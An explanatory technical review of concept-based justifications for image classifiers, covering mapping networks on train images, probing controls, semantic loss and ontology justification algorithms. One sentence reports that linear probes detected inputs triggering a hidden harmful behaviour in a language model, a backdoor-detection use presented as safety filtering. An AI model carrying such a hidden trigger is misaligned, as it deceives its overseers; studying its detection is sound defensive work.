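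The mapping networks were much smaller and typically more accurate, especially when labels were scarce. They benefit from the main network's training on 25,000 images, which taught it to pick out the features that distinguish trains. In this sense, the activations are closer to the concepts than the pixels are. The comparison covered only concepts that were both relevant and easy to detect, so the result does not extend to open roofs.

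### What the mapping networks respond to

A mapping network with more than ten thousand inputs might detect a concept through a meaningless correlation. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked for this by occlusion. They slid a grey square across an image, ran each altered image through the main network, and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. This produced a map of the regions that affect that output when covered.

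In the examples, the maps reflect the logic of the concept as well as its location. One image shows a freight train with exactly two freight wagons, the number a freight train needs here, and covering either wagon lowered the output for FreightTrain. Another image shows a train with two long wagons. The concept tested was whether the train has at least one long wagon, and the output fell only when the square partly covered both.

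They produced 1,200 maps, from twelve mapping networks and 100 images, and report that they could make sense of the map in 94% of the images. They judged this by eye, knowing which concept each map was for, so the 94% depends on how lenient they were. Still, it is good evidence that the mapping networks usually respond to the right wagons. The maps don't show how the main network reaches its output, because a classifier trained directly on the pixels could produce the same maps.

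### Finding the activations that matter

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also developed a procedure, Input Reduce, to find a small set of activations from which a mapping network can detect a concept. It starts at the main network's last layer. If this layer has 100 neurons, the procedure trains a mapping network on all 100 activations, measures its validation accuracy, ranks the activations by importance and drops the lowest 20%. It then trains a new mapping network on the remaining 80, then on 64, and so on. It keeps the set with the highest accuracy, choosing the smaller set if two tie.

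When several rounds in a row bring no improvement, the procedure moves one layer towards the input. It adds all of that layer's neurons to the best set so far and starts dropping neurons again. It stops when a whole layer brings no improvement. The final set may not be the best one, because the procedure tries only a few of the possible sets.

These are the accuracies on the test images, in per cent, before and after the selection:

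| Main network | Concept | All activations | Selected activations | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN_A (10,480 activations) | Has a freight wagon | 93.67 | 92.63 | 453 |
| | WarTrain | 97.19 | 99.30 | 4 |
| | EmptyTrain | 99.37 | 99.42 | 2 |
| | Has a reinforced car | 99.50 | 99.28 | 4 |
| NN_B (10,464 activations) | Has a freight wagon | 96.76 | 96.29 | 2,374 |
| | PassengerTrain | 94.85 | 94.33 | 1,107 |
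| | LongTrain | 96.70 | 97.01 | 534 |
| | FreightTrain | 95.23 | 94.93 | 1,247 |
| NN_C (10,608 activations) | Has a freight wagon | 94.59 | 95.00 | 519 |
| | RuralTrain | 98.20 | 99.16 | 7 |
| | MixedTrain | 94.84 | 97.50 | 14 |
| | Has a long wagon | 98.13 | 98.14 | 12 |

On average, 5% of the activations were enough, but few concepts were near that average. Six concepts needed between 2 and 14 activations, and the other six needed between 453 and 2,374. Accuracy rose in seven cases and never fell by much more than a percentage point. A likely reason for the gains is that 800 images are too few to learn which of ten thousand activations to ignore.

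The theory does not predict which concepts need few activations. WarTrain and EmptyTrain, which define type A, need four and two activations, respectively. PassengerTrain has the same role in defining type B but needs more than a thousand. The selected activations are sufficient for the mapping network, but others may carry the same information, and the main network may depend on those instead.

Ponomarev and Agafonov looked for concepts throughout the network, not just in its final part. They trained nine main networks on the trains, using a small convolutional design and two standard ones, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. For each concept, accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer up to a peak and then fall. Accuracy for concepts close to the output in the theory, such as EmptyTrain, peaked near the end of the network. In a ResNet-18 trained on type A, accuracy for the concept of having an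 empty wagon peaked at layer 14 and then fell. They suggest that the network uses information about empty wagons to recognise an empty train and doesn't need it in later layers.

That is a guess about the computation, but it might explain the long wagons in NN_B. The 2021 mapping networks received activations only from the end of the main network, which may by then have replaced information about individual wagons with information about the whole train. A concept that a mapping network cannot detect there may have been easy to detect in earlier layers.

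The pattern also shortens the search. Ponomarev and Agafonov's algorithm starts with the concepts closest to the output in the theory. For each later concept, the algorithm starts at the layer where the concept it helps define was easiest to detect, then works back towards the input until accuracy stops improving. Each trial can take dozens of minutes, and in their example the algorithm found the best layers after trying 23 of 50 combinations of concept and layer.

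### Reading all concepts at once

Another way to avoid the search is to use all layers and train one mapping network for all concepts. Agafonov and Ponomarev introduced this design in *Ontology-Based Post-Hoc Explanations via Simultaneous Concept Extraction* (2022). Their *RevelioNN* (2023) provides a software library that implements it for convolutional networks with a yes-or-no output.

Their simultaneous mapping network compresses each layer of the main network separately. A convolutional layer produces several grids of activations, each showing where in the image a pattern occurs. The mapping network forms weighted combinations of these grids and averages each combination over the image, leaving perhaps 20 numbers per layer. It then joins the numbers from all layers and passes them through several shared layers. A separate branch for each concept outputs that concept's probability. As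 with the trains, a concept that the network does not detect counts as absent, and the library adds its negation under a name that begins with "Not".

Because one network outputs all the probabilities, its training can take the theory into account. For this purpose, Agafonov and Ponomarev offer an optional semantic loss, which penalizes outputs that conflict with logical constraints. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraints hold, computed as if the outputs were probabilities of independent events.

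Suppose that for some image the outputs are 0.4 for LongTrain, 0.9 for FreightTrain and 0.8 for LongFreightTrain. The theory requires a long freight train to be exactly a train that is both. Two kinds of outcome satisfy this:

- All three concepts apply, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.
- LongFreightTrain does not apply, and neither do LongTrain and FreightTrain together, with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.128.

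The total is 0.416, and the penalty is −ln 0.416 ≈ 0.88. Raising the output for LongTrain to 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.38, and lowering the output for LongFreightTrain to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.49. The calculation uses no label, so the mapping network can also learn from unlabelled images. Agafonov and Ponomarev report good results when only some of the images have labels, but they give no numbers.

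The semantic loss is useful for getting accurate facts, because true facts about trains satisfy the theory, so outputs that violate it must contain an error. But it also makes agreement with the theory less informative about the main network. If separately trained mapping networks produce facts that fit the theory, this is only weak evidence that the main network's activations are organised along similar lines, because the training labels already obey the theory. A semantic loss weakens this evidence further, because it trains the mapping network to make its outputs fit whatever the activations contain. The problem would be worst if the constraints included the output class, because the mapping network could then work backwards from signs of the main network's output to facts that would justify it. A comparison with a mapping network trained without the semantic loss would show how much of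 the agreement is due to it.

### Present, readable and used

People may conclude from a mapping network's 97% accuracy that the main network has the concept. They could mean that the activations contain the information, that a simple classifier can read it from them, or that the main network uses it. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

We learn little about a network from the mere presence of concept information in its activations. Any image of a train determines whether the train is long. If a layer's activations preserve most of the image, a large enough classifier could learn to work this out from them, as it could from the pixels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the same point about language models, arguing that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task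 from it. Mapping networks are a kind of probe. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing either, since the probe may have been too simple or had too little data.

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe itself contributes by also training it on a meaningless control task. Their real task was to label words by part of speech, using the activations of the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. Because the labels are random, a language model would not have learned to represent them, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

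| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can learn random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy alone can also hide differences between the networks being probed. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of the model with untrained layers, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one.

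By this standard, the mapping networks for the trains have sensible hidden layers of ten and five neurons, but they have very many inputs. With all 10,464 activations of NN_B as input, the larger design has about 105,000 adjustable weights and constants to set from 800 images. Input Reduce helps, although its purpose was different. With four activations as input, the same design has 111 weights and constants, so it has far less capacity to work out a concept on its own.

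De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran no control task, but open roofs partly serve as one. The mapping networks failed on open roofs despite having the same activations and number of images as for other concepts, so they cannot extract just any property of a train. In a proper control task, randomly labelling individual images would not work, because images, unlike words, do not recur in the test data, so every probe would score 50%. One could instead give a random label to each combination of wall and roof shape and label each image by its first wagon. But the choice of control affects the result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's version because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same label in the control task, which reduces the task to memorising a list.

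A more pressing worry for the trains is that a mapping network may detect the main network's output instead of the concept. All empty trains are of type A, so labeling every train that NN_A classifies as type A as empty would be fairly accurate, with errors mainly on war trains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in two language models with seven and eight billion parameters. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from the model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves everything that position can predict. All 50 probes did better on the real labels. The same control for the trains would shuffle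 the EmptyTrain labels among images with the same output. A mapping network that had detected only type A would then do about as well as before.

None of these controls shows that the main network uses a concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one of the networks trained this way with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

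Most of this information came from pretrained word representations. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of network with random representations, accuracy was only 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The 2021 train networks learned only from trains, but many image classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Agafonov and Ponomarev give such a network, a ResNet-18, as an example of a main network. A concept that a mapping network detects in it may be left over from pretraining.

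A probe can detect LongTrain in NN_C, but this would be true whether the network takes length as a sign of type C or only represents it as a by-product of counting different kinds of wagon. Because of this kind of ambiguity, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which can then be tested by changing the activations.

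They also describe safety filtering, for which detection is enough. Simple linear probes almost perfectly identified inputs that trigger a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model. Detection is also enough if a justification is meant to show that the output is right given what the image contains, because the concept facts then only have to be true. But naming the properties that led the network to its output requires more than accurate mapping networks.

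### Reducing the need for labels

The train images come with concept labels, but for other datasets people must provide them. Labelling 1,000 training and validation images for eleven concepts takes 11,000 yes-or-no judgements, and in medicine each might need a specialist. *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies* (Patronilo, 2025) treats this labelling as a main drawback of mapping networks. It proposes training a new network with two parts, one that identifies concepts in the image and one that derives the output from them. This training needs no concept labels, but it produces a new classifier rather than explaining an existing one.

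*Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) goes further in using the theory to train the network. Its system, BAOBAB, converts an ontology into a circuit that computes how consistent an image network's predictions are with the axioms. The training signal resembles the semantic loss, and the network learns concepts it never receives labels for.

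Several sets of facts may fit the axioms equally well. Suppose a network learns from images labelled only as type B or not, together with the axiom that type B trains are passenger trains or long freight trains. It could classify every type B train as a passenger train without violating the theory. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. BAOBAB's designers show that a network which predicts each concept independently cannot express its uncertainty properly in such cases, and they propose a mixture of predictions with one component for each justification. Shortcuts are a serious problem for a method that produces explanations, because the resulting justification would be logically valid but state something false about the image.

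Models trained jointly on images and text, such as CLIP, can also provide concept labels. CLIP estimates how well an image matches a phrase. According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, researchers have used CLIP to build classifiers around named concepts without labelling images for each one. In principle, CLIP could also label training images for a mapping network. The mapping network would then learn CLIP's mistakes, and CLIP may match phrases like "at least two freight wagons" less accurately than "striped".

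### Beyond small image classifiers

Agafonov and Ponomarev tested their library on drawings of geometric shapes and photographs of pizza. The pizza network recognises a class called MeatOrVegetables, which the ontology defines through ingredients such as bacon, pepperoni, tomatoes and onions. In their example, the mapping network detects pepperoni, and an occlusion map locates it correctly on the pizza. Photographs are a harder test than drawings, but the pizza network is a ResNet-18 with only about 11 million parameters, and the theory is again a short definition based on a few visible ingredients.

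The method can also be applied to data other than images. In *Studying Trustworthiness of Neural-Symbolic Models for Enterprise Model Classification via Post-Hoc Explanation* (2024), Smirnov, Agafonov and Shilov applied the simultaneous mapping network to a classifier of business diagrams. The classifier receives the number of nodes of each of 20 types, such as "goal" or "process", and assigns the diagram to one of eight classes. The concepts are the node types. Smirnov and colleagues compared classifiers trained in three ways. They found that 15 of the 20 concepts were easiest to detect in the classifier with additional inputs computed from rules about node types, and concluded that this classifier deserves the most trust.

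That conclusion does not follow, because the presence of each node type is already in the input. Detecting it in the activations shows only that the network has not discarded it. The additional inputs repeat the same information in another form, which is reason enough to expect higher accuracy. Small differences in accuracy are also weak evidence with 112 diagrams in total.

In a convolutional network, a neuron's position corresponds to a place in the image, and most methods for locating concepts depend on this. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) notes that vision transformers, now a popular alternative, lack such a direct correspondence, and describes concept extraction in computer vision as largely confined to convolutional networks. The lack of correspondence affects concepts tied to parts of an image more than concepts that apply to the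 whole image, because a mapping network needs only a list of activations for the latter.

Some work from 2026 connects networks and ontologies in the opposite direction, starting with a neuron and searching for a concept that describes it. Dalal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, draw on a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, so nobody has to choose a short list of concepts in advance. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies the idea to networks that recognise musical genres and instruments. It uses DL-Learner, the program that Ferreira and colleagues used to learn theories. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, DL-Learner searches for a combination of sound tags that covers the recordings that activate the neuron and excludes the others. *Understanding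 Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) observes that such descriptions identify the objects a neuron responds to, but not the visual properties that cause the response.

These descriptions could serve as concept facts, but the audio ontology is a flat list of tags, with no axioms that lead from them to an output. Network size is therefore only part of the obstacle. The 2026 experiment on language models shows that probes work in networks with billions of parameters, but justifying such a model's output also requires a theory in which that output is a concept. This theory is easier to write for a model that sorts documents into a few classes than for one that answers arbitrary questions.

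## Computing the minimal sets

Given the theory and the concept facts for an image, a program can search them for justifications of the main network's output. A theory may have thousands of axioms, but a derivation usually needs only a few. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used an algorithm that Horridge described for ontologies. It repeatedly leaves out some of the statements and uses a reasoner to check whether the rest still entail the output.

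### Finding one justification by deletion

Let S be a set of statements that entails the output φ. The simplest algorithm deletes statements from S one at a time:

1. Choose a statement in S that has not yet had its turn.
2. Test whether the other statements in S entail φ.
3. If they do, delete the chosen statement. If they don't, keep it.
4. Repeat until every statement has had its turn. The remaining set is a justification.

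Suppose S contains the two definitions behind type B, an unrelated axiom about type C, and the three concept facts for image i₁. The algorithm then runs as follows:

| Chosen statement | Do the others entail TypeB(i₁)? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain | Yes | Delete |
| LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | No | Keep |
| TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | No | Keep |
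| LongTrain(i₁) | No | Keep |
| FreightTrain(i₁) | No | Keep |
| ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) | Yes | Delete |

The four remaining statements are the justification that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give for this image.

The algorithm needs to test each statement only once because entailment is monotonic, so a later deletion cannot make a statement it has kept unnecessary. When it tested LongTrain(i₁), S also contained the two definitions, along with FreightTrain(i₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(i₁), and these did not entail the output without LongTrain(i₁). The algorithm later deleted ¬PassengerTrain(i₁). Since removing a statement cannot add consequences, the two definitions and FreightTrain(i₁) do not entail the output on their own, and LongTrain(i₁) is still necessary. The same argument applies to every other statement the algorithm keeps.

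The order of deletion makes no difference for i₁, which has only one justification here. It can matter when there are several. Let image i₄ show the imaginary train with one long passenger car and two freight wagons, and suppose the mapping networks correctly detect all three concepts. The relevant statements, with short names, are:

- Passenger: PassengerTrain(i₄)
- Long: LongTrain(i₄)
- Freight: FreightTrain(i₄)
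- Def-LFT: LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
- Def-B: TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

If the algorithm starts with Passenger, it deletes this fact, because the other four statements still entail that the train is of type B. All four are then necessary, so the algorithm returns them. If it starts with Long, it deletes that fact. Freight and Def-LFT are then no longer needed, so it deletes them too and returns {Passenger, Def-B}. The algorithm never deletes Def-B, so the result depends on which of the other four statements comes first. With a random order, the algorithm returns the two-member justification three times out of four.

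### Finding all justifications with a hitting-set tree

Horridge finds every justification with an algorithm that Reiter published in 1987 for diagnosing faulty systems, such as electronic circuits. In a circuit, the algorithm looks for combinations of components that together produce a fault. Horridge applies it to an ontology by treating the statements as the components and the conclusion as the fault.

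The algorithm builds a tree:

1. Find one justification by deletion and write it at the root.
2. Draw a branch for each statement in that justification. At the end of the branch, remove this statement from the original set, along with any statements removed higher up on the same path.
3. If the remaining statements still entail the output, find a justification among them, write it at the end of the branch, and continue from there. If they don't, the path ends.

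For i₄, a tree that starts from {Passenger, Def-B} has seven nodes:

| Removed on the path | Justification among the remaining statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {Passenger, Def-B} |
| Passenger | {Long, Freight, Def-LFT, Def-B} |
| Def-B | None |
| Passenger, Long | None |
| Passenger, Freight | None |
| Passenger, Def-LFT | None |
| Passenger, Def-B | None |

The algorithm finds every justification. Let J be any justification. If the justification at the root is not J, it has a member outside J, because J is minimal and cannot contain a different justification. The branch that removes this member leaves J intact, so the remaining statements still entail the output and the tree continues with another justification. If that isn't J either, the same step applies again. Each step removes another statement, so the path must eventually reach J.

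A hitting set contains at least one member of every justification, so removing it blocks all of them. The paths that end in "None" give the minimal ways to do this for i₄:

- {Def-B}
- {Passenger, Long}
- {Passenger, Freight}
- {Passenger, Def-LFT}

Removing both Passenger and Def-B also works, but it is not minimal because removing Def-B is enough. In ontology debugging, the minimal removal sets are the possible repairs. For a neural network, they show how much the derivation depends on each concept fact. No single fact is indispensable for i₄, but removing either LongTrain(i₁) or FreightTrain(i₁) eliminates the only justification for i₁.

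The size of the tree depends on which justification is at the root. With the four-member justification there, the tree for i₄ has eleven nodes, and {Passenger, Def-B} appears at three of them. The program needs to compute this set only once, because it can reuse any known justification that the removals on a path have left intact. It can also abandon a path if another path has already removed the same statements. Horridge describes both shortcuts as essential for acceptable speed.

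Peñaloza mentions a variant that keeps some statements fixed. If the theory is fixed, only the concept facts can vary, and the justifications for i₄ shrink to {Passenger} and {Long, Freight}. The program then has three statements to test, however large the theory is. The variant is useful for someone who trusts the axioms and wants to know which observations mattered, but the justifications no longer show how those observations lead to type B.

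### How much computation this takes

The deletion algorithm needs one entailment test per statement, or 29 tests for the complete train theory plus three concept facts. This would be impractical for a medical ontology with hundreds of thousands of axioms. Horridge's algorithm therefore starts with a small set and adds related statements until the set entails the conclusion, before it starts deleting. For i₁, it could start with the definition of TypeB and the three concept facts. These are not enough, so it would add the definition of LongFreightTrain, which shares terms with them. It would never have to test the axiom about type C.

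In real ontologies, a few such steps can bring in almost the whole ontology. A program can limit the search by first extracting a module, a part of the ontology that is guaranteed to contain every justification for the conclusion. In one version of SNOMED with more than 380,000 axioms, these modules contain about 53 axioms on average. The program can also speed up the deletion phase by trying to discard half of the statements at once.

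No such technique helps if there are simply too many justifications. Horridge gives an example that uses only axioms of the form "every C is a D". Suppose that two routes lead from A₀ to A₁, one through B₁ and the other through C₁:

- A₀ ⊑ B₁ and B₁ ⊑ A₁
- A₀ ⊑ C₁ and C₁ ⊑ A₁

Two more routes lead from A₁ to A₂, and so on up to Aₙ. This takes 4n axioms, but the conclusion A₀ ⊑ Aₙ has 2ⁿ justifications, one for each combination of routes. With n = 20, there are 80 axioms and 1,048,576 justifications.

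The cost also depends on the logic. Peñaloza's survey includes these results on worst-case running time:

| Language | One justification | All justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Routes in a graph | Polynomial | Polynomial time from each justification to the next |
| EL, a lightweight logic with ⊓ and ∃ | Polynomial | Not polynomial even relative to the number of justifications, unless P = NP |
| ALC, an expressive logic that adds ¬, ⊔ and ∀ | Exponential | Exponential |

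The result for EL means that finding all the justifications for a conclusion can take a very long time even when there are few, because it is hard to establish that there are no more. In expressive logics, the search adds proportionally less time, since a single entailment test can already take exponential time. Peñaloza shows that, for any logic in which entailment is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, checking one justification or a complete list of them is in the same complexity class as entailment. The train theory is written in an expressive logic, with negation, disjunction and counting, but it is small enough to be manageable.

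Real ontologies are usually far from the worst case. Horridge tested the hitting-set method on 72 biomedical ontologies from BioPortal, an online collection, with a limit of ten minutes per conclusion. In 65 of them, the program found every justification for every conclusion in the test. In all but six, it took at most ten seconds for 99% of the conclusions. But one conclusion had 837 justifications, and the program had found 1,494 for another when it ran out of time.

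The size of the tree largely depends on how much the justifications overlap. With n justifications that have two members each and no members in common, the tree has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, which is over two million for n = 20. The program could handle hundreds of justifications in the BioPortal ontologies only because the justifications shared many axioms.

### Black-box and glass-box methods

Deletion and the hitting-set tree are black-box methods. They use the reasoner only to answer yes-or-no questions about entailment, so they work with any reasoner for any monotonic logic. A glass-box method modifies the reasoner to record which statements it uses in each derivation.

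Ozaki and Peñaloza (2018), in *Consequence-Based Axiom Pinpointing*, developed such a method for reasoners that apply rules to derive new consequences from old ones. Each original statement has its own name as a label. When several statements lead to a consequence together, the reasoner joins their labels with ∧ ("and"). When it finds another way to derive the same consequence, it adds the new label with ∨ ("or"). For i₄, this works as follows:

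1. Passenger and Def-B yield TypeB(i₄), with the label Passenger ∧ Def-B.
2. Long, Freight and Def-LFT yield LongFreightTrain(i₄), with the label Long ∧ Freight ∧ Def-LFT.
3. LongFreightTrain(i₄) and Def-B yield TypeB(i₄) again. Its label becomes (Passenger ∧ Def-B) ∨ (Long ∧ Freight ∧ Def-LFT ∧ Def-B).

This final label is the pinpointing formula. It is true for exactly those selections of statements that entail the output, and each bracket is a justification. The same formula can be rearranged as

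Def-B ∧ (Passenger ∨ Long) ∧ (Passenger ∨ Freight) ∧ (Passenger ∨ Def-LFT).

Now each of the parts joined by ∧ is one of the four minimal removals. A pinpointing formula can also be much shorter than a list of justifications. In the example with 20 pairs of routes, a formula with 20 brackets, one per pair, replaces a list of more than a million sets.

The main drawback is that a modified reasoner has to look for every derivation, while an ordinary one can stop at the first. According to Peñaloza, this means switching off important optimisations, and some kinds of reasoner may never finish once modified. Ozaki and Peñaloza prove that their method always finishes for ALC and takes at most exponential time, like the reasoner it extends.

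A compromise, which Peñaloza calls grey-box, is to record only the statements used in the first derivation and then apply the deletion algorithm to them. Horridge compared a method of this kind with a pure black-box search for single justifications. On BioPortal ontologies without contradictions, recording made the search about three times faster on average, which Horridge considered hardly worth the effort of modifying a reasoner. Recording helped more with contradictory ontologies, and in one of them it cut the time to find a justification from 193 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

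Another option is to translate the reasoner's steps into propositional logic, which has only whole statements joined by words such as "and" and "or". For i₄, there are three steps:

- Passenger ∧ Def-B → TypeB(i₄)
- Long ∧ Freight ∧ Def-LFT → LongFreightTrain(i₄)
- LongFreightTrain(i₄) ∧ Def-B → TypeB(i₄)

These implications are called Horn clauses. A program for propositional logic keeps them fixed and searches for minimal subsets of the five original statements from which TypeB(i₄) follows. It doesn't need to interpret wagons or roles, and researchers have spent decades making such programs fast. In 2020, Peñaloza named PULi, which uses a similar method, as the only system able to find all justifications for all 5,415,670 of SNOMED's conclusions about how its named concepts relate.

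For a theory as small as the trains theory, a black-box method is easier to set up and fast enough. The pinpointing formula is still useful there as a compact record of how the justifications relate.

### Removing superfluous parts

The deletion algorithm either keeps an axiom or deletes it whole, although the derivation for i₁ needs only one direction of each definition and doesn't need the mention of passenger trains. Without these superfluous parts, the justification becomes:

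- LongTrain(i₁)
- FreightTrain(i₁)
- LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain ⊑ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ⊑ TypeB

This version has as many members as the original, but a reader can follow it from top to bottom.

Horridge, Parsia and Sattler (2008), in *Laconic and Precise Justifications in OWL*, gave an exact definition of justifications without superfluous parts. (OWL is the standard language for ontologies on the web.) Let O be the original statements and let O* be the set of everything that O entails. Let δ(J) be the result of splitting the members of J into the smallest possible pieces. To split a nested expression, δ introduces new names for its parts. J is a laconic justification for φ if

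- J is a justification for φ whose members come from O*, so they can be weaker than the statements in O;
- δ(J) is also a justification for φ, so every piece is necessary;
- no piece in δ(J) can give way to a strictly weaker one that is no longer than the original, with the result still a justification for φ.

The last condition applies to numbers, for example. Suppose one concept fact is that a train has at least three freight wagons, and the conclusion is that it is a freight train. Two are enough for that conclusion, so a laconic justification would contain "at least two" instead.

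If J is laconic, then δ(J) is a precise justification. People are more likely to want to read J because it stays closer to normal axioms. For repairs, δ(J) is more useful because an author can delete one of its separate pieces and lose as little other information as possible.

The definition of a laconic justification is too permissive on its own. O* contains TypeB(i₁) itself, so this single statement counts as a laconic justification for the output. Horridge and colleagues therefore consider only weakened versions of the axioms that people wrote. Their program replaces parts of an axiom with ⊤ (everything) or ⊥ (nothing) and checks whether the conclusion still follows. For example, replacing PassengerTrain with ⊥ in PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain ⊑ TypeB leaves LongFreightTrain ⊑ TypeB.

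### Masking

Superfluous parts can also hide reasons for a conclusion. Horridge and colleagues call this masking and illustrate it with abstract concepts. In their example of internal masking, there are two axioms:

- B ⊑ ¬C ⊓ D
- B ⊑ C ⊓ ¬D

Nothing can be a B, because it would have to be both C and not C, and both D and not D. Either contradiction would be enough, but both involve the same two axioms, so there is only one justification. Someone who resolves only the contradiction about C may be surprised that there still can't be a B.

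External masking hides an axiom completely:

- B ⊑ D ⊓ ¬D ⊓ C
- B ⊑ ¬C

The axiom B ⊑ D ⊓ ¬D ⊓ C rules out any B by requiring it to be both D and ¬D, so the axiom forms a justification alone. No justification includes B ⊑ ¬C, although the two axioms also contradict each other about C. A program can find the justification {B ⊑ C, B ⊑ ¬C} only after splitting the longer axiom.

Different justifications can also reduce to the same laconic justification. If an ontology contains A ⊑ B ⊓ C, A ⊑ B ⊓ F and B ⊑ D, there are two justifications for A ⊑ D. They differ only in C and F, which are not needed for the entailment, so both reduce to {A ⊑ B, B ⊑ D}.

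Masking could occur with trains if a single mapping network detected a combined concept and output, for example, (PassengerTrain ⊓ LongFreightTrain)(i₄). This fact and Def-B would form one justification, although the train is of type B for two reasons. With separate facts for PassengerTrain and LongFreightTrain, each reason would have its own justification.

To see how common masking is, Horridge and colleagues examined 11 published ontologies with between 38 and 1,625 axioms. Five averaged more laconic than ordinary justifications per conclusion, which indicates internal or external masking. Another five averaged the same number of each. The last, a chemistry ontology, averaged fewer laconic justifications, and in one case six ordinary justifications reduced to two laconic ones.

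They found an example in DOLCE, an ontology of very general categories. One of its axioms defines a quale as a region that is also an atomic part of a region. This definition is the only ordinary justification for the conclusion that every quale is a region, but there are three laconic justifications. One keeps only the part of the definition that says a quale is a region. The other two instead use the part that says a quale is an atomic part of a region, together with other axioms stating that every part of a region is a region. Deleting only "region" from the start of the definition would therefore not remove the conclusion.

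Laconic justifications took longer to compute than ordinary ones, but Horridge and colleagues considered the average times acceptable for use in an ontology editor. The chemistry ontology was the slowest, at about 100 seconds per conclusion, compared with 20 seconds for ordinary justifications.

### Showing only one justification

Many users would prefer one short explanation to a complete list. For i₄, the shortest justification is {Passenger, Def-B}, meaning that the train is of type B because it is a passenger train. This is correct according to the theory, but someone who reads only this might wrongly expect the train to lose its type if its passenger car carried squares instead of circles. The car would then be a freight wagon, and the train would still be of type B, as a long freight train with three freight wagons.

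If a program shows the first justification it finds, the choice can depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the axioms in a file. This matters most when the concept facts contain errors. For about 14% of the images that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested with NN_A, some justifications relied on a wrong concept fact while others did not. A user shown only one justification could easily have seen one that relied on a wrong fact.

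Choosing the shortest justification makes the result less arbitrary, but length depends on how people wrote the theory. If an author splits a definition into two axioms that are both necessary, every justification that uses the definition becomes longer, although the theory entails the same things. Short justifications also tend to use the most abstract concepts, as the four-member one for i₁ does. A shorter derivation is no more likely to match what the network did. A program could instead rank justifications by the probability of their concept facts, but showing only the top one would still hide the alternatives.

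Showing every justification can be overwhelming, and a few are sometimes enough. Horridge found more than 550 justifications of the same form for a contradiction in a travel ontology, all of which came from data values of the wrong type. After Horridge corrected the types, six remained.

A program can check with little computation whether a justification is the only one. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to compute the core, the set of statements that all justifications share. A statement belongs to the core if the output no longer follows when that statement alone is removed from the original set. If every statement in a justification belongs to the core, no other justification exists. In the paper's experiments with more than 100,000 conclusions from 95 ontologies, over 85% had only one justification. Those conclusions were about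 how general concepts relate, so the share may differ for facts about individual images.

For i₁, the check takes four entailment tests, which confirm that its justification is the only one. For i₄, removing Passenger from the five original statements is enough to show that another justification exists. The program could then use the pinpointing formula to present both in one sentence: the train is of type B because it is a passenger train, and also because it is a long freight train.

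## Uncertain, wrong, missing and contradictory concept facts

The algorithms that compute justifications treat the concept facts as true, but the mapping networks that supply those facts sometimes produce errors. Not every error ends up in a justification, so the accuracy of the facts doesn't measure how often the justifications are right.

### The 2021 test

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested the whole method on 1,000 images for each train network. All the images showed trains of the type that the network had learned to recognise. Four mapping networks per main network supplied the concept facts, and a program then looked for justifications of the output. Each image fell into one of four groups:

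| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct, some incorrect | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN_A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| NN_B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| NN_C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A justification counted as correct if it used only concepts that the mapping networks had extracted correctly, whether or not the main network had used those concepts.

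Leite and colleagues report correct justifications in 90% of cases, the average of the first column. If only one justification per image has to be correct, the figures rise to 99.8%, 96.3% and 99.5%. This lenient standard suits users who see every justification and can compare them with the image.

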